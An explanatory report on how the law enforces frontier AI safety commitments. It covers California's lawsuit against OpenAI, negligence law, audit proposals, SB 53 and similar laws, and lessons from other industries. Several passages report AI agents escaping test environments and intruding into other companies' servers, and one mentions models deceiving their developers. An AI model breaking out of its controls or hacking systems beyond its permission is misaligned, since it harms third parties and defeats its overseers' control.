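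### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face breach and other intrusions. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The state is therefore using a policy that OpenAI adopted voluntarily as part of its case that the company's public statements were misleading.

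California relies on its Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers a community. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The allegations were untested in court when filed, and OpenAI may defeat them.

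The possible cost depends heavily on what counts as a violation. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents against the two named OpenAI entities, the penalty would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. A court could instead count each misleading statement, as a California judge did with Johnson & Johnson's deceptive marketing communications for medical implants. An appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million in that case in 2022. California also wants OpenAI to surrender profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it works, which could cost far more than $400,000.

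Further breaches are difficult to detect, even for a state with subpoena powers. The attorney general's office told the Los Angeles Times that it did not know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI mostly sent public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office.

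The threat of a lawsuit under deception law can make a developer keep its existing promises, but it can also lead the developer to write weaker ones next time. Weaker promises are harder to break, so a company's lawyers have good reason to replace "we will" with "we may".

### Published standards in negligence cases

An injured person can sue a developer for negligence without showing that it misled anyone. They must prove that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the harm. Courts often look at published standards to decide what reasonable care required. If most frontier developers isolate their cyber tests from the internet, a victim can argue that a company was careless not to do the same, even if it never signed a commitment to.

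Following common practice is evidence that a company took reasonable care, but it is not conclusive. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for cargo lost in a storm because the boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could therefore find an AI developer negligent even if it followed every industry standard.

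The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later proposed comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose a $50 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $10 billion loss by one percentage point. It would prevent an expected $100 million of harm, so omitting it would be negligent under this test. The test includes losses to strangers, which a company's own calculation leaves out.

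A developer's own framework can also serve as evidence in court, particularly if the developer called a safeguard necessary and then left it out. Courts are usually reluctant to treat an internal policy as the legal standard, because that would punish companies for setting stricter standards than the law requires. How much weight they will give to frontier safety frameworks is unsettled.

AI developers already face negligence lawsuits. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* mentions seven cases filed in California in November 2025 that accuse OpenAI of negligence, wrongful death and other wrongs over ChatGPT's responses to people in distress. Someone harmed by stolen weights would have a harder case, because the thief's choices would come between the developer's carelessness and the injury. Courts also often refuse to compensate people for purely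 financial losses if they had no dealings with the defendant. In a catastrophe, the damage might exceed the company's total assets.

### A proposal for frontier AI auditing

An auditor can find a breach before something goes wrong, while regulators and injured people usually act afterwards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed that independent experts use non-public information to check developers' claims about safety and security, and compare companies' practices with relevant standards. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social effects such as addiction to AI.

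Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. AAL-1, the best of current practice, is a time-limited audit of particular systems that relies heavily on information from the company. At AAL-2, auditors have more access, rely less on the company's statements and look at the organisation as a whole. AAL-4 involves continuous checks that could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

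These levels are needed because "audit" can describe anything from a week of interviews to permanent access. The White House Accord calls for an external auditor but does not specify a level. Two signatories could therefore both say they had passed an audit when only one auditor had seen the evidence needed to find a serious problem.

An auditor chosen and paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, use standard terms of engagement and wait before moving between auditing and the industry. They also want an urgent search for other ways to pay for audits. Several of the paper's 48 contributors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and might benefit from a larger market for these services, although those organisations also employ many of the people who know how to do the work.

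Under the proposal, audit results would lapse automatically once their main assumptions stopped being true, for example after a company changed its model. This suits learned systems much better than a one-year certificate. But an audit has no penalty of its own, so a company could decline one or ignore an unwelcome result. The proposal therefore also calls for clear liability rules and incentives to adopt auditing.

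### Laws that bind companies to their own frameworks

California's SB 53 makes developers' own safety frameworks legally enforceable. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it at least once a year. They must also publish reports on new models and send state officials summaries of the risks from using models internally.

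Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, and the amount depends on the severity of the violation.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar aims and will give companies 72 hours to report a safety incident. The EU enforces the duties in its AI Act rather than enforcing companies' frameworks directly, but the European Commission can take commitments under the Code of Practice into account when it sets a fine. The Commission can also demand information, test a model and order a company to restrict or withdraw it.

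| Law | Dates | Maximum fine | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Attorney general, through the courts |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Attorney general, through the courts |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission, subject to review by the EU's Court of Justice |

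By November 2026, Illinois had also followed California, with a law that adds a requirement for outside audits. SB 53 lacks this requirement, so California learns about a company's compliance mainly from the company itself. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which a group led by Scott Singer wrote for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, urges California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI and to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

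SB 53 punishes a developer for breaking its current framework, but the developer can still weaken that framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. State laws also face federal opposition. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the California Department of Justice says that the attorney general has opposed three federal attempts to prevent states from regulating AI.

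### Enforcement so far

No fines are publicly known under SB 53 or the EU's rules for general-purpose models. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the clearest allegation that a developer broke SB 53. The allegation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI had treated as "High" in cyber capability. The group argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misbehaviour by such a model and that OpenAI had released it without them.

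OpenAI said it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model could also act on its own over long periods. A court could interpret the sentence for itself, but the dispute shows how a company can gain from unclear drafting. After the release, it can choose the most convenient reading and defend it by saying that, as the author, it knows what it meant.

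SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face breach, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law's definition of a critical safety incident deals mostly with physical injury, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers, so an agent can break into another company's servers without clearly meeting that definition. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the lack of coverage a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

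In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose its confidential information. The attorney general sued in November without waiting for an amendment, and both of his claims rest on older, more general laws. These laws cover conduct that the drafters of SB 53 had not anticipated, but they give developers much less guidance on what to do.

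### When compliance pays

A simple calculation shows how large a penalty has to be to change a company's decision. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and, if the company leaves it out, someone detects the breach 30 per cent of the time. On money alone, compliance pays if

0.3 × loss on detection > $50 million

The loss on detection must therefore exceed $50 million ÷ 0.3, or about $167 million.

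| Loss on detection | Expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million, SB 53's maximum for one violation | $0.3 million | Breaking the promise is $49.7 million cheaper |
| $3 million, New York's maximum for a repeat violation | $0.9 million | Breaking the promise is $49.1 million cheaper |
| $167 million | $50 million | The costs are about equal |
| $1.2 billion, or 3 per cent of a $40 billion turnover | $360 million | Keeping the promise is $310 million cheaper |

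Better detection would not make the $1 million fine a deterrent, because even a company certain of being caught would save $49 million by not complying. With a $1.2 billion fine, compliance would pay even if the chance of detection were only a little over 4 per cent. A fine set as a percentage of turnover also grows with the company. At 3 per cent, it reaches $167 million once turnover passes about $5.6 billion.

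The calculation assumes that detection always leads to the maximum fine. If a court imposed that fine in only half of detected cases, the necessary loss would double to $333 million. Appeals can also delay payment for years. But prosecutors may find many violations in one course of conduct, and 167 violations of SB 53 at the maximum rate would reach the threshold.

It also leaves out most of what a company might lose besides the fine. Customers may leave, victims may sue and a court may halt a profitable product. The safeguard could also save money by preventing incidents that harm the company. Delaying a launch might cost far more than the $50 million spent on the safeguard. And executives do not always do what is best for the company. One who expects a large bonus this year may care little about a fine four years from now.

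Many people also keep promises because they think they should, a motive missing from the table. High fines can even discourage honesty, because a company facing a $1.2 billion penalty has more reason to hide the evidence, and SB 53 depends on companies reporting their own incidents. Lower penalties for prompt disclosure and much higher ones for concealment would reduce this problem.

### RAND's study of other industries

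Other industries give some idea of how these incentives work in practice. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared security rules in sectors such as health care, electricity, defence and nuclear power in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study for RAND. They describe the study as covering seven sets of rules, although their table lists eight. They also interviewed 17 people from government, cyber security and the AI industry.

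Companies that assessed their own compliance often fell short. The US health department relied mainly on self-assessment in the early years of its patient data rules. When it began auditing a sample of organisations, it found widespread non-compliance, and many lacked basic safeguards. The Department of Defense let contractors certify their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found missing multifactor authentication and poor protection of sensitive information. Many contractors now need an independent assessment to remain eligible for contracts.

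The electricity industry tried voluntary standards for decades. After a blackout in 1965 cut off more than 30 million people, an industry body, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), ran the standards. Some companies did not fully comply, and NERC itself asked for legal powers. Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout. The industry's experts continued to write the rules, which federal regulators then approved.

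Some agencies had legal powers but too few staff to use them. The number of staff investigating breaches of health data fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023 while complaints rose. Private checks also had faults, since some scanners used to certify companies that handle card payments missed known weaknesses. Mitch and colleagues also found that regulators seldom imposed penalties. They usually gave companies a chance to correct the problem and saved punishment for serious, repeated or wilful violations.

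The study compares four possible approaches for AI:

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security standards enforced by government | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for companies that sell to government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

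These ratings are judgements, and the researchers could not get enough data to determine which kind of regime produces the best security. They studied protection against theft and intrusion, where an auditor can check for specific measures such as multifactor login. An auditor checking whether a model will behave well has no such list. The finding about self-assessment probably applies to model behaviour too, since a company judging its own model has the same reasons to be lenient as one judging its own security, and a vaguer standard to apply.

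### The nuclear industry's example

American nuclear operators offer the most encouraging example of an industry policing itself. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident, and every US nuclear power operator belongs to it. INPO sends teams, including experienced staff from other operators, to inspect each plant about every two years. It grades the plants and shares the grades at a meeting of the operators' chief executives, which puts peer pressure on those whose plants do poorly.

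The grades also affect what operators pay to the industry's mutual insurer. INPO keeps its detailed reports confidential, which encourages staff to be frank but prevents the public from checking its work. US plants have become much more reliable since the 1980s, but INPO's contribution is hard to isolate because the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened its supervision over the same period. Both organisations missed a serious fault at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's lid.

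The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because operators believed that another accident at any plant could end the whole industry. AI developers are only partly in this position. The intrusions of 2026 brought scrutiny to all of them, but when one company has an accident, its competitors may also gain its customers.

AI also lacks several other conditions that helped INPO:

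- **Limited competition.** Most electricity companies in 1979 had regional monopolies and could recover approved costs from their customers. They could share safety lessons without losing business, while frontier developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods.
- **A regulator with a licence to withdraw.** The NRC can suspend or revoke an operator's licence, so an operator that ignored INPO risked attention from a body that could close its plant. No US agency licenses frontier models.
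- **Full membership.** An American company cannot run a reactor unnoticed. AI developers work in several countries, and some publish their weights for anyone to use.
- **Agreed measures of good performance.** Nuclear inspectors can compare emergency shutdowns, radiation doses and equipment failures across plants. AI evaluators still disagree about what many test results mean.

An AI institute could begin by having companies share information about incidents and send safety staff to inspect one another. Insurers and large customers could then take the institute's findings into account. But if no regulator backed the institute, a company that received a bad grade could leave.

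### Voluntary and binding rules compared

Supporters of voluntary rules point out that companies can change them quickly. Anthropic rewrote its policy several times in three years. By contrast, a review cited by Mitch and colleagues found that the US government had not updated its cyber security guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade. A fixed legal test for dangerous models could become useless within months yet remain compulsory. Detailed rules can also lead companies to complete checklists instead of thinking about their own risks, and may burden small companies more than large ones.

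The science is immature as well. *Trust but Verify* describes a dilemma for governments: if they act early, they may entrench policies that do not work, and if they wait, the public may suffer serious harm. A voluntary framework lets companies try different methods, and governments can later require the ones that work.

Critics reply that a developer may see little point in paying for strong security if its competitors do not, and that it can abandon a promise when keeping it would mean falling behind. Discretionary wording makes this easier, since it is hard to show that a company has broken a promise to do what is "appropriate". The company also usually judges its own compliance, and experience with health data and defence contracts gives little reason to trust that judgement without checks.

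Much of the argument for flexibility concerns the content of the rules. It is a good reason to keep today's biology tests out of law, but not a good reason to let a company hide an incident or assess its own compliance. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) proposed separating the content of rules from the checking of compliance, under the motto "trust but verify". SB 53 follows it by letting companies design their own safeguards while requiring them to disclose and follow them.

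That compromise still lets a company choose a low standard and meet it. Governments could set minimum standards for practices that are better understood, such as protecting model weights against ordinary criminals, reporting intrusions to their victims and sealing test environments. Less is known about questions such as whether a model would deceive its developers, so governments would have to rely for longer on companies' arguments and on outsiders with enough access to challenge them.
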